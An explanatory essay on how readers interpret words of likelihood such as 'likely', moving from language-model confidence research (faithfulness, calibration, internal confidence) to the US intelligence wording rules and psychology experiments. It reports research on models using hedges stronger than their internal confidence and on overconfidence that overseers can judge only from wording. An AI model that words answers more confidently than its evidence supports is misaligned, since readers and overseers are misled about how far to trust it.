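# How people understand the confidence that language models express in words

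## What it means to misunderstand a model's confidence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often use words that indicate how certain an answer is. Hedges, such as "probably" and "I think", weaken a claim, while strengtheners, such as "definitely" and "I am certain", make it stronger. People who use or check a model's answers have to judge from these words how far to trust them. Psychologists have studied for more than half a century the trouble people have interpreting such words from each other. Language models add a further difficulty because it is unclear what a word like "likely" conveys when no person chose it.

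Suppose someone asks a model when a small-town bridge opened and gets the reply "It likely opened in 1932." Four numbers bear on this answer (the values are illustrative):

- **Internal confidence, 0.60.** Put the same question to the model many times and 60% of its replies give 1932.
- **The model's translation of the word, 0.70.** Asked separately what probability "likely" stands for, the model writes 70%.
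- **Perceived confidence, 0.80.** Going by the text, the reader thinks the model gives its answer an 80% chance of being right.
- **Accuracy, 0.55.** Of all the answers that the model words this way at this level of internal confidence, 55% are correct.

A reader who trusts the model's confidence as they perceive it expects 80 such answers in a hundred to be right, and 55 are. The error of 0.25 splits into parts:

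0.80 − 0.55 = (0.80 − 0.70) + (0.70 − 0.60) + (0.60 − 0.55) = 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05

Only the 0.10 gap between the reader's 0.80 and the word's 0.70 is a misunderstanding. The 0.10 gap between the word and the internal confidence is the model's error, because it used a word too strong for its confidence even by its own translation of words into numbers. Researchers call this a failure of faithfulness. The last 0.05 is overconfidence, which would remain even if the model chose the right word and the reader understood it correctly.

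These parts can cancel. Someone who reads "likely" as 0.55 misreads the word by 0.15, but ends up with exactly the right expectation because the misreading offsets an error in the other direction. A study that reports only the total error would miss this misreading. Conversely, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) point out in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* that a model with perfectly calibrated internal probabilities can still mislead a reader through its choice of word alone.

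Suppose a model says "likely" when its confidence is 0.70, and a reader takes the word to mean 0.80. Calling that 0.10 difference the reader's misunderstanding assumes that the model uses the word correctly. If most English speakers also take "likely" to mean 0.80, we could just as fairly say that the model misuses it.

### What the model could have meant

When the CIA analyst Sherman Kent worried about how readers took the phrase "serious possibility", he could ask the colleagues who had agreed on it what odds they had in mind. Whether a language model has anything in mind is disputed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that it does not. When someone says "a bat is stuck in the window", the speaker's intention determines whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. They extend this point to words whose meaning shifts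 with context, including modal words such as "might", and then to language in general. They conclude that because models plausibly lack the required intentions, their outputs have no literal meaning, though people can still learn true things from them.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) more cautiously leaves open whether a model can intend to use words the way its language community does. It also warns against setting a test so strict that ordinary speakers, including children, would fail it.

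Experimenters do not need to settle this, but they need a substitute for an intention. They have used at least three, and the choice affects which errors a study can find.

**Internal confidence.** Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, hold that a model's wording should match its internal confidence in each claim. They score a response by

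faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

where decisiveness is how certain the claim sounds, from 0 to 1, and the average runs over the claims in the response. For the bridge, with the reader's 0.80 as the decisiveness, the score is 1 − |0.80 − 0.60| = 0.80. The shortfall of 0.20 lumps together the reader's part and the model's part of the error. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) has the same feature, because it takes the strength of each hedge from studies of human readers.

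*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) sets aside how people interpret these words. It defines a word's meaning for a model as the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it uses that word. A model could therefore use "perhaps" in a way no human would and still count as consistent. Even by this lenient standard, the meanings shift with the task. For GPT-5, a word's average differed from the actual internal confidence by about 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets.

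Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models eleven expressions, one at a time, and asked them to translate each into a number from 0 to 100. They assume that this number is the belief a model means to convey when it uses the expression. But a model that translates "likely" as 70 may write "likely" when its internal confidence is 60% or 95%, and the task would not show this.

A model may express the level of confidence that someone told it to express. In one experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), the prompt instructed the model to say that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The researchers spread these styles evenly over the questions, so "I am not sure" could accompany an answer with high internal confidence. This is a good way to test readers, but it doesn't test whether models choose their words well. In *Causal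 Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model chooses the word, but the prompt defines "Likely" as 0.6 to 0.7 and "Almost certain" as 0.9 to 1.0.

A number estimated from a model's accuracy is also sometimes mistaken for a word's meaning. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fit a number to each expression based on how often the answers containing it are correct. For GPT-4o on science questions, "almost certain" gets 0.68, compared with 0.92 for human readers. The fitted number measures how well the word predicts accuracy, and it can be far from anything a speaker could mean. For example, the same table gives "likely" a value of zero, probably because the fit was based on few uses of the word.

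Internal confidence seems the best of these standards for deciding whether people misjudge how sure a model is, since it varies from answer to answer with the model's actual state. The translation is still needed to work out whether a misjudgment comes from the model's choice of word or from the reader's interpretation of it.

### Understanding a hedge and believing it

Perceived confidence is the probability a reader thinks the model attaches to its answer, while human confidence is the probability the reader gives to the answer being correct. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) draws on the psychology of communication for this distinction. Listeners weigh the reliability of the source and the plausibility of the content, so they can understand a claim without believing it. Someone who reads "I am almost certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia" can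 put perceived confidence at 0.95 and human confidence at zero without misunderstanding the model.

The question participants answer determines which of the two a study measures. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked annotators how likely the AI model appeared to consider its answer correct, which measures perceived confidence. Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely the answer was to be correct, and their "calibration gap" is the difference between this human confidence and the model's own. They also describe the gap as one between the model's confidence and people's perception of it, which is accurate only if readers have little besides the text to go on. Their participants mostly had little else. On multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5, people who saw the model's answer scored 51% and the model scored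 52%. A general distrust of chatbots could still make the two quantities differ, and treating them as the same would be a serious mistake with an expert reader, such as a doctor checking a diagnosis.

Yona and colleagues blur the same distinction when they define decisiveness as the probability a reader would give to a claim being true, based only on the response. This definition excludes the reader's knowledge of the subject, but the reader's opinion of language models can still affect the probability.

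A study of human confidence therefore needs one more term in the sum. Suppose the reader remembers the bridge looking older than 1932 and gives the answer a probability of only 0.50. Human confidence is then within 0.05 of accuracy, which looks excellent, but the reader still overestimates the model's confidence by 0.20.

### Words, stated numbers and plain assertions

A model can also give its confidence as a number, such as "I am 80% sure". This removes most of the reader's guesswork about meaning, but Ulmer and colleagues note that people take round figures as approximate. A number does not reduce the other parts of the error, because a model can produce an unfounded "80%" as easily as an unfounded "very likely".

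Researchers often use one term for confidence expressed in words and confidence expressed in numbers. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) counts both as explicit confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, measure "linguistic confidence" as a score from 0 to 10 that the model writes out. Results about such scores may not hold for verbal hedges.

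Readers also take an answer with no marker, such as "It opened in 1932," as confident, and models give many such answers. Yona and colleagues gave five Google and OpenAI models an ordinary question prompt and found no expressions of uncertainty, even where repeated sampling showed that the model was quite unsure. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but any measurement still needs to account for unhedged answers. Liu and Cohan do so by counting the absence of a hedge as a marker when they test how well a model's markers keep the same ranking by internal confidence from one dataset to the next. Much of the consistency they found depends on including unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was 0.86 with those sentences and 0.39 without them.

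### Scoring confidence against accuracy

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with the share of answers that are correct: of the answers given at 0.70, 70% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weight each gap by the group's share of all answers:

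ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Take ten answers at two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. It uses the absolute value of each difference, so 0.15 could equally come from underconfidence or from a mixture of overconfidence and underconfidence.

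Discrimination is the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

AUC = (pairs where the correct answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The table has 6 correct and 4 incorrect answers, which makes 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Ties matter more for words than for decimals, because a model that uses only three or four expressions will often give two answers the same confidence.

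A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Conversely, halving every confidence in the table raises the ECE to 0.225 but leaves the AUC at 0.71. An AUC of 0.71 is also less useful than it may sound. In the paper's simulation at that level, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones.

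Both formulas require numbers, so someone has to assign one to "likely", and the result can depend on that choice. If a model writes "likely" on a hundred answers and 55 are correct, the ECE is 0.15 using the model's own value for "likely" (0.70) and 0.25 using the reader's (0.80).

### Where internal confidence comes from

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to sum to one. If the raw values are 0.30, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, the confidence in A is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. For short free answers, Steyvers and colleagues used a variant called P(True). They showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true" as its confidence.

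Another method requires only the model's text. Yona and colleagues sampled 20 further answers to each question and had a second model judge which ones contradicted the original. They defined internal confidence as one minus the share of contradicting answers, so 8 contradictions in 20 give 0.60. For their open-ended questions, Zhang and colleagues grouped sampled answers by meaning and computed how widely they spread across the groups. This score, called semantic entropy, is not a probability, so it can't be meaningfully subtracted from a reader's estimate of 0.80.

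None of these is the model's "true" confidence. Zhang and colleagues make this point about token probabilities, which they found bunched near 1 in models trained to follow instructions. Terranova and colleagues found that in free-form answers, token probabilities reflect the fluency of the text more than confidence in the claim. Confidence in four mutually exclusive options should total 100%, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports average totals from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the model itself had supplied the answer. P(True) was among the methods that exceeded 100%.

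Resampling has a different weakness because it measures the stability of a model's answers, so a model that repeats the same popular error twenty times scores 1.0. Yona, Geva and Matias accept this, and on their account "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again. Few readers are likely to take it that way. These weaknesses make the 0.10 gap between word and internal confidence in the bridge example less certain than it looks, because another method might have put the internal confidence at 0.75 and reversed the sign of the gap.

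Outsiders usually cannot make even these imperfect measurements. Chat interfaces do not normally display token probabilities, and Terranova and colleagues note that the programming interfaces of leading commercial models often do not provide them either. Anyone who can query the model can resample it, but this requires many extra answers per question and a way of comparing them. An overseer who receives a finished report from a model and cannot rerun it can judge the model's confidence only from the report's wording.

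## Intelligence agencies' rules for words of likelihood

Government officials often act on written reports that they cannot check themselves, so intelligence agencies have tried to set fixed meanings for words such as "likely". Their rules give each word a number that doesn't depend on what a particular writer had in mind, and so provide another standard for judging whether a reader has understood the word correctly. The American rules go back to a misunderstanding in 1951.

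### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies judged, in a joint National Intelligence Estimate for senior officials, that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". As Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

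Kent then put the same question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed to the wording. Each had a somewhat different figure in mind, ranging from 20% to 80%. This troubled Kent more than the chairman's misreading. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether the Board had spent five months agreeing on words without agreeing on what they meant.

The chairman misread the phrase by Kent's standard of 65%, but he may have read it as the Board member who meant 20% intended. The writers had no common number, so there was no single standard for judging a reader's error. The difficulty of finding an intention behind a language model's "likely" therefore has a human precedent, at least in texts that a committee writes.

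### Kent's chart and the poets

Kent and a fellow Board member, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, decided that the estimate had mixed two kinds of statement. Sometimes the evidence lets an analyst judge the odds. At other times the analyst can say only that something is neither certain nor impossible, and Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for these cases. In a race with ten horses, he wrote, it is possible that any of them will win, even the one with three legs, but we also know that the odds against that horse are overwhelming. Since "possible" doesn't state any odds, a modifier can't raise or lower them, so Kent's first rule was that "possible" takes no modifier. This excludes "serious possibility", "distinct possibility" and "barely possible".

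The two men drew up a chart for statements that do express odds. They first listed eleven phrases and attached a number to each, but abandoned this version because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. In their second version, they started with the numbers and used only five levels of likelihood.

| Term | Probability | Margin | Resulting range |
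|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | ±6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | ±12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | ±10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | ±10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | ±5 | 2–12% |

The chart has no term for a chance of 15%. It is also inconsistent with the note beneath it, although Kent wanted each word to have a fixed value. He lists "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not", which is 30% in the chart, but in the note he explains "unlikely" as odds of three to one against, or 25%. In the note he also takes "almost certain ... not" to leave a chance of five percent or less, while the chart gives 7%. These differences fall within the chart's margins and would rarely have misled anyone.

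Kent noted in a footnote that a 30% chance of something grave is important news, but an analyst who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than intended. He could only suggest using more words. In another footnote, he discussed doubled expressions such as "we believe it likely". If each part means 75%, multiplying them gives 56%, although the writer presumably meant 75%. Kent thought writers add "we believe" out of modesty, so he would have let only "likely" indicate the odds. A chatbot's "I think it's probably 1932" raises the same question, but its reader has no rule like Kent's for interpreting it.

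Kent called himself a "mathematician" and his opponents "poets", which he admitted was a mild reproach. The poets held that someone writing about uncertain human affairs can convey only a general sense. One of them complained that artificial definitions give language a bogus precision. They also wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" for a flavor that the approved terms lacked. Kent replied that this flavor was a hint of odds that the writer lacked the evidence to state.

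He conceded that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that they will miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer follows the chart. This seems to me the poets' best point, since an agency can require its writers to follow a chart but can't make readers interpret the words that way.

Kent gave up the idea of printing the chart in every estimate, partly because nobody on the staff could tell the director of central intelligence that a phrase he had just written in was not permitted. The specialists who interpreted aerial photographs also had their own definitions. Their "possible" meant roughly what Kent meant by "probable", and their "probable" meant his "almost certain", so an official who applied Kent's chart to their reports would have underestimated how sure they were.

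### What analysts and officials took the words to mean

Kent's essay appeared with a survey of how people in government understood such expressions. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reports answers from 240 intelligence analysts and from 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts' questionnaire listed 41 expressions without context. For each expression, the analysts chose a probability from 0 to 100 in steps of ten or marked it "not applicable". The policy officers answered a shorter version.

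Wark considered respondents to agree on an expression if at least 70% gave an answer within 10 points of the most common one and fewer than 20% rejected the question. Sixteen of the 41 expressions met both conditions. In this selection, the first five did and the last four did not.

| Expression | Most common answer (analysts / policy officers) | Share within 10 points (analysts / policy officers) |
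|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 / 90 | 99% / 94% |
| Highly likely | 90 / 80 | 80% / 81% |
| Probably | 75 / 70 | 90% / 86% |
| Likely | 70 / not asked | 83% / not asked |
| Unlikely | 20 / 20 | 80% / 79% |
| Might | 50 / 50 | 66% / 59% |
| Believe | 70 / 70 | 55% / 54% |
| Possibly | 50 / 50 | 53% / 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 / 70 | 49% / 55% |

The survey partly supports Kent. People broadly agreed on "almost certainly" and "probably", at values close to those in his chart. But they put "unlikely" at 20%, below both of his figures, and they did not agree on "believe", although Kent listed "we believe" as equivalent to "probable". The analysts still disagreed on "serious possibility". Their answers had two separate peaks, and the main range ran from 25% to 95%.

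The 50% figure for "possibly" may be misleading. Wark recorded a range as its midpoint, so a respondent who agreed with Kent that "possible" could cover anything from 10% to 90% was counted as answering 50%.

Wark also reports that policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities than analysts, but in his table the officers' most common answer was lower for "highly likely" and "probably", the same for "almost certainly" and "unlikely", and higher for "serious possibility". The gaps were at most 10 points, whereas individual answers for "probably" ranged from about 50% to 90%. Disagreement between individuals was therefore a bigger problem than any general difference between analysts and policy officers.

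Even the agreed expressions met a fairly loose standard, which required only 70% of respondents to fall within a 20-point band. True agreement may also have been lower than the survey suggests. Wark acknowledged that colleagues could have conferred over their answers and that people who disliked putting numbers on words probably did not reply.

### The rules in ICD 203

The agencies returned to the problem several times. In a history published by the CIA, an official from the 1970s describes more than ten years of discussion and some experiments, with results "not thus far impressive". Pressure for a common standard grew after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 Congress required reviews of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees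 the US agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) in 2007.

The current rules on wording come from the 2015 version of ODNI's *Analytic Standards*. Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two sets of seven terms. The directive prints the sets as rows, but they appear here as columns.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
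| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Unlike Kent's chart, this scale has no gaps between its terms, but neighboring ranges share an endpoint, so 80% is both "likely" and "very likely". "Almost certain" covers 4 percentage points and "likely" covers 25, so an analyst who puts an event at 56% and one who puts it at 79% should both write "likely". A reader who takes the word to mean 70% could be 14 points above the first analyst's estimate, even though both followed the rule.

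ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets of terms. If an analyst calls one event "likely" and another "probable", a reader may look for a difference the analyst didn't intend. A report that mixes the sets must include a disclaimer that the terms express the same probability.

Under the directive's standard on accuracy, the customer should receive the message the analyst intended. Analysts therefore have to be clear about the likelihood, timing and nature of what they expect, which also lets others check later whether they were right. This makes a reader's misunderstanding a fault in the report, even if the analysis is sound. But the directive has no procedure for finding out how customers interpret a word, and it doesn't require analysts to print the scale in their reports. It is enforced through training for analysts and reviews of what they write.

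The scale has not changed since 2015. Later amendments covered annual training and the ombuds, an official who hears analysts' concerns about standards and objectivity. ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 203 in April 2026. In August 2026, ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* page dated the most recent approval to June 2023.

### Likelihood and confidence level

Research on language models generally treats confidence as a probability. Intelligence analysts call that probability the likelihood and distinguish it from the "confidence level", a term that the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) uses for how sound and stable the basis of a likelihood judgment is.

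Two coins illustrate the difference between likelihood and confidence. Someone has tossed the first coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins have heads on both sides and half have tails on both sides. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for each coin. This judgment deserves high confidence for the first coin, because another toss will hardly change it, but much less for the second, because a single toss will move the probability to 0% or 100%.

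The same can happen with a political forecast. If a well-placed source reports that a ruling council is evenly split and will draw lots between two candidates, an analyst can put each candidate's chances at 50% with high confidence. An analyst who knows only the two names might also say 50%, but with low confidence.

ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" would break the rule, and a hurried reader might remember only the word "high". The analyst has to write that an attack is unlikely and explain in a separate sentence how good the basis for this judgment is.

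Researchers at the National Intelligence University trace this rule to complaints from senior officials. Their paper, which ODNI released in 2024, uses information up to April 2019. Under guidance from 2013, analysts preparing material for the president's daily briefing were to state probability and confidence separately, and the 2015 directive extended the practice.

The researchers found that the confusion continued, and they blame the lack of a definition. The 2007 directive told analysts to state their level of confidence but did not define the levels. Most agencies used high, moderate and low, but they disagreed about what each level required. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. The 2015 text lists factors that confidence may be based on, including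 the quantity and quality of sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but it still doesn't explain how to distinguish high confidence from moderate. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most reports.

The paper also questions how far likelihood and confidence can be separated. It gives as a plausible pairing a judgment, held with moderate confidence, that the fictional country of Sylvania will "probably" invade its neighbor. It calls the pairing of "almost certainly" with low confidence nonsensical, since poor evidence could hardly justify near-certainty. An even chance, however, can reflect either good evidence or none. The paper sets out four options for the agencies: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing.

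British analysts have more guidance. They assign one of three ratings using a tool that covers the information available, the rigor of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

Chatbots have no such convention. "I'm fairly confident that the bridge opened in 1932" could describe the probability that the date is right or the quality of the evidence for it. Experimenters who translate the phrase into a percentage are treating it as a probability, though an intelligence officer might well take it as a description of the evidence.

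### "Likely" on four scales

Other organizations assign different probabilities to the same words. Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s, and according to the UK government, all of the country's intelligence assessment bodies now use an updated version. NATO's 2016 intelligence doctrine includes a five-step scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has its own scale for its report authors.

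| Scale | "Likely" | Next term up |
|---|---|---|
| US (ICD 203) | 55–80% | "very likely", 80–95% |
| UK | about 55–75% | "highly likely", about 80–90% |
| NATO | 60–90% | "highly likely", over 90% |
| IPCC | 66–100% | "very likely", 90–100% |

An event with an 85% chance is "very likely" in an American report and "highly likely" in a British one, but only "likely" on the NATO and IPCC scales. A 62% chance is "likely" on all three intelligence scales but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale, where that term covers 33% to 66%. The IPCC's ranges overlap by design, so a 95% chance counts as both "likely" and "very likely", though an author would normally choose the stronger term.

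The choice of scale can decide whether a writer counts as overconfident. If 58% of the claims someone calls "likely" turn out to be true, that rate is within the American and British ranges for the word but below the NATO and IPCC ones. The same holds for a language model, and readers usually can't tell from a chatbot's reply which scale applies, if any.

The British yardstick leaves gaps between its ranges, such as the one from 75% to 80%. It also uses "realistic possibility" for about 40% to just under 50%, though Kent wanted to ban such modified forms of "possibility". The UK government says that academic research informed the choice of terms and that they match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, note that such vocabularies vary greatly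 and that only a few have been tested empirically. Experiments give reason to doubt that readers follow the scales.

### Whether analysts follow the rules

Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should use the yardstick and explain any other wording for probability. In practice, analysts seem to follow the yardstick less strictly. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, found that analysts expressed uncertainty in a wide variety of ways and did not use all of the official phrases. They may also have used some official phrases in a different sense from the official one, which is worse for readers because the wording gives no sign of the difference.

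In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. The analyst also recalls that "likely" and "unlikely", which are both ICD 203 terms, appeared frequently, presumably in their everyday sense and without reference to the ranges. This is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because it is one person's recollection in an opinion piece that argues for a simpler scale of four terms. That scale would define "possible" as 30% to 50%, although it was the one word Kent wanted to leave without odds.

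Intelligence professionals are more positive when asked about the standards as a whole. Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin (2022), in *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence*, surveyed 108 of them and found that they strongly supported ICD 203 and believed their organizations complied with it well. But the directive also covers sourcing, objectivity, timeliness and much else, so a respondent could accurately report good overall compliance even if their office ignored the likelihood scale.

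ODNI has described more direct checks, including evaluating hundreds of finished reports from across the agencies and surveying thousands of analysts and managers every year. Under ICD 203, the findings of its reviews go to Congress and the agencies concerned. But even a careful reviewer, who can see that "likely" is an approved term, cannot tell whether the analyst's own estimate lay between 55% and 80% unless the analyst recorded a number.

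## Experiments on how people read other people's words of likelihood

An official scale defines "likely" for writers, but only experiments can show how readers interpret it. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1960s, with students, doctors, intelligence analysts and members of the public. The phrases came from human writers or from the researchers' own lists, so the results describe the part of the error that comes from readers, not from language models.

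### How researchers measure the meaning of a word

The simplest design asks for a single number, as Wark did with analysts and policy officers. It is quick, but someone who thinks "likely" covers everything from 60% to 90% has to pick one value, so the data don't show that range. Asking for a lowest, a best and a highest value captures some of it. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, used single numbers and ranges, and also asked which expressions suited 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%. The three methods gave highly consistent results.

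Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) used a fuller method in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*. They described each word by a membership function, a curve that scores every probability from 0 (the word does not fit it at all) to 1 (the word fits it perfectly). Participants saw probabilities as partly colored spinners rather than as numbers. They compared two spinners at a time and judged which one the word described better and by how much. The resulting curves also predicted separate judgments of which of two words better suited a given spinner.

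Later researchers often use a shortcut that needs only three numbers per word. Ho and colleagues join the lowest, best and highest values with straight lines, which gives a triangle:

fit = (p − lowest) ÷ (best − lowest), for p between lowest and best

fit = (highest − p) ÷ (highest − best), for p between best and highest

The fit is zero outside the triangle. Suppose the reader who took "likely" to mean 0.80 in the bridge example gives 0.60 as the lowest value and 0.95 as the highest.

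| Probability | Fit with "likely" |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0 |

The steps from 0.80 to 0.70 and from 0.70 to 0.60 counted equally in the earlier sum, but this reader would half accept "likely" for 0.70 and not accept it at all for 0.60.

Curves for different words also show where a speaker should switch from one word to the next. If the same reader's curve for "very likely" rises from zero at 0.75 to a peak at 0.90 and falls back to zero at 1.00, "likely" and "very likely" fit 0.85 equally well, with a score of 0.67. "Likely" is the better word below 0.85, and "very likely" is better above it. Ho and colleagues average everyone's curves and then find the boundaries for the whole group in the same way.

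Real readers' curves are less regular. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, tested 20 graduate students on words such as "likely" and "probable", using spinners that showed probabilities from 50% to 95%. They derived 40 curves for these two words, using two measurement methods. Twenty curves peaked in the middle, but 17 kept rising to 95%. So for some readers a 95% chance is the best example of "likely", while others think it deserves a stronger word.

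Each student's curves were consistent between two sessions, usually a day or two apart, with a correlation that averaged 0.86. But the curves differed so much between students that Rapoport and colleagues called averaging them meaningless. That seems too strict for designing a scale for many readers, but it is a fair warning against treating the average curve as a description of any one reader.

### Agreement on averages, disagreement between individuals

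*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, despite differences in instructions and context. "Possible" was an exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. "Always" averaged 98% and "certain" 95%, while "impossible" and "never" each averaged 1%.

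They also found that "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, it is 30 points short of certainty, so "very likely" should be 15 points short, at 85%.

Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018 and kept the 35 expressions that at least four studies had examined. The average probability people assigned ranged from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", and the averages were spread fairly evenly except for a gap in the middle. "Perhaps" averaged 50% and the next expression, "reasonably possible", 62%, so a writer who wants to convey 56% has no common word to use. The figure for "impossible" is well above Mosteller and Youtz's 1%, but it is based on five studies and has a standard error of 3.6 points, so the two results may not conflict.

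For 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies that Vogel and colleagues pooled differed from one another by more than chance would explain. A pooled average, however precise, also doesn't measure how far apart two readers are. Vogel and colleagues' conclusion that there is a common consensus on the 35 expressions is therefore hard to accept without qualification.

Ho and colleagues' data on intelligence analysts show both things. They asked 34 Canadian analysts to rate how well each phrase fitted each multiple of 10% from 0% to 100%, and compared the results with those of 27 British analysts who had done a similar task. The table gives the average best-fitting probability for each phrase, with the standard deviation (how widely individuals spread around the average) in brackets.

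| Phrase | Canadian analysts | British analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 28% (32) | 17% (18) |
| Very unlikely | 26% (26) | 18% (21)* |
| Unlikely | 37% (28) | 28% (22) |
| Even chance | 55% (18) | 50% (not given) |
| Likely | 73% (19) | 74% (10) |
| Probably | 75% (20) | 79% (10) |
| Very likely | 86% (11) | 83% (8) |
| Almost certainly | 88% (15) | 89% (17) |

*The British analysts rated "highly unlikely" instead.

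The Canadian and British analysts' averages for "likely" are about one point apart. But if the answers followed a bell curve, two Canadian analysts picked at random would differ by about 21 points on average, and two British analysts by about 11. An organization could therefore predict the average reading of "likely" very well and still have little idea how a particular official will read it.

The averages for the low phrases are less reliable. A mean of 28% for "remote chance" with a standard deviation of 32 suggests that a few analysts gave very high figures, perhaps because they misunderstood the task. The halving rule works well for "very likely" in the Canadian group, where it predicts 87% and the average was 86%. It does worse for "very unlikely", where it predicts 18% and the average was 26%.

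Doctors, too, agree more closely as groups than as individuals. Kong, Barnett, Mosteller and colleagues (1986), in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, found almost identical medians for physicians, medical students and other professionals on 12 expressions. In a University of Illinois survey, *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of the answers ran from 65% to 75% for "likely" and from 90% to 98% for "almost certain". These ranges are narrow, but they leave out half of the answers. Vogel and colleagues note that individual readings of "likely" in Reagan and colleagues' study ran from 50% to 95%.

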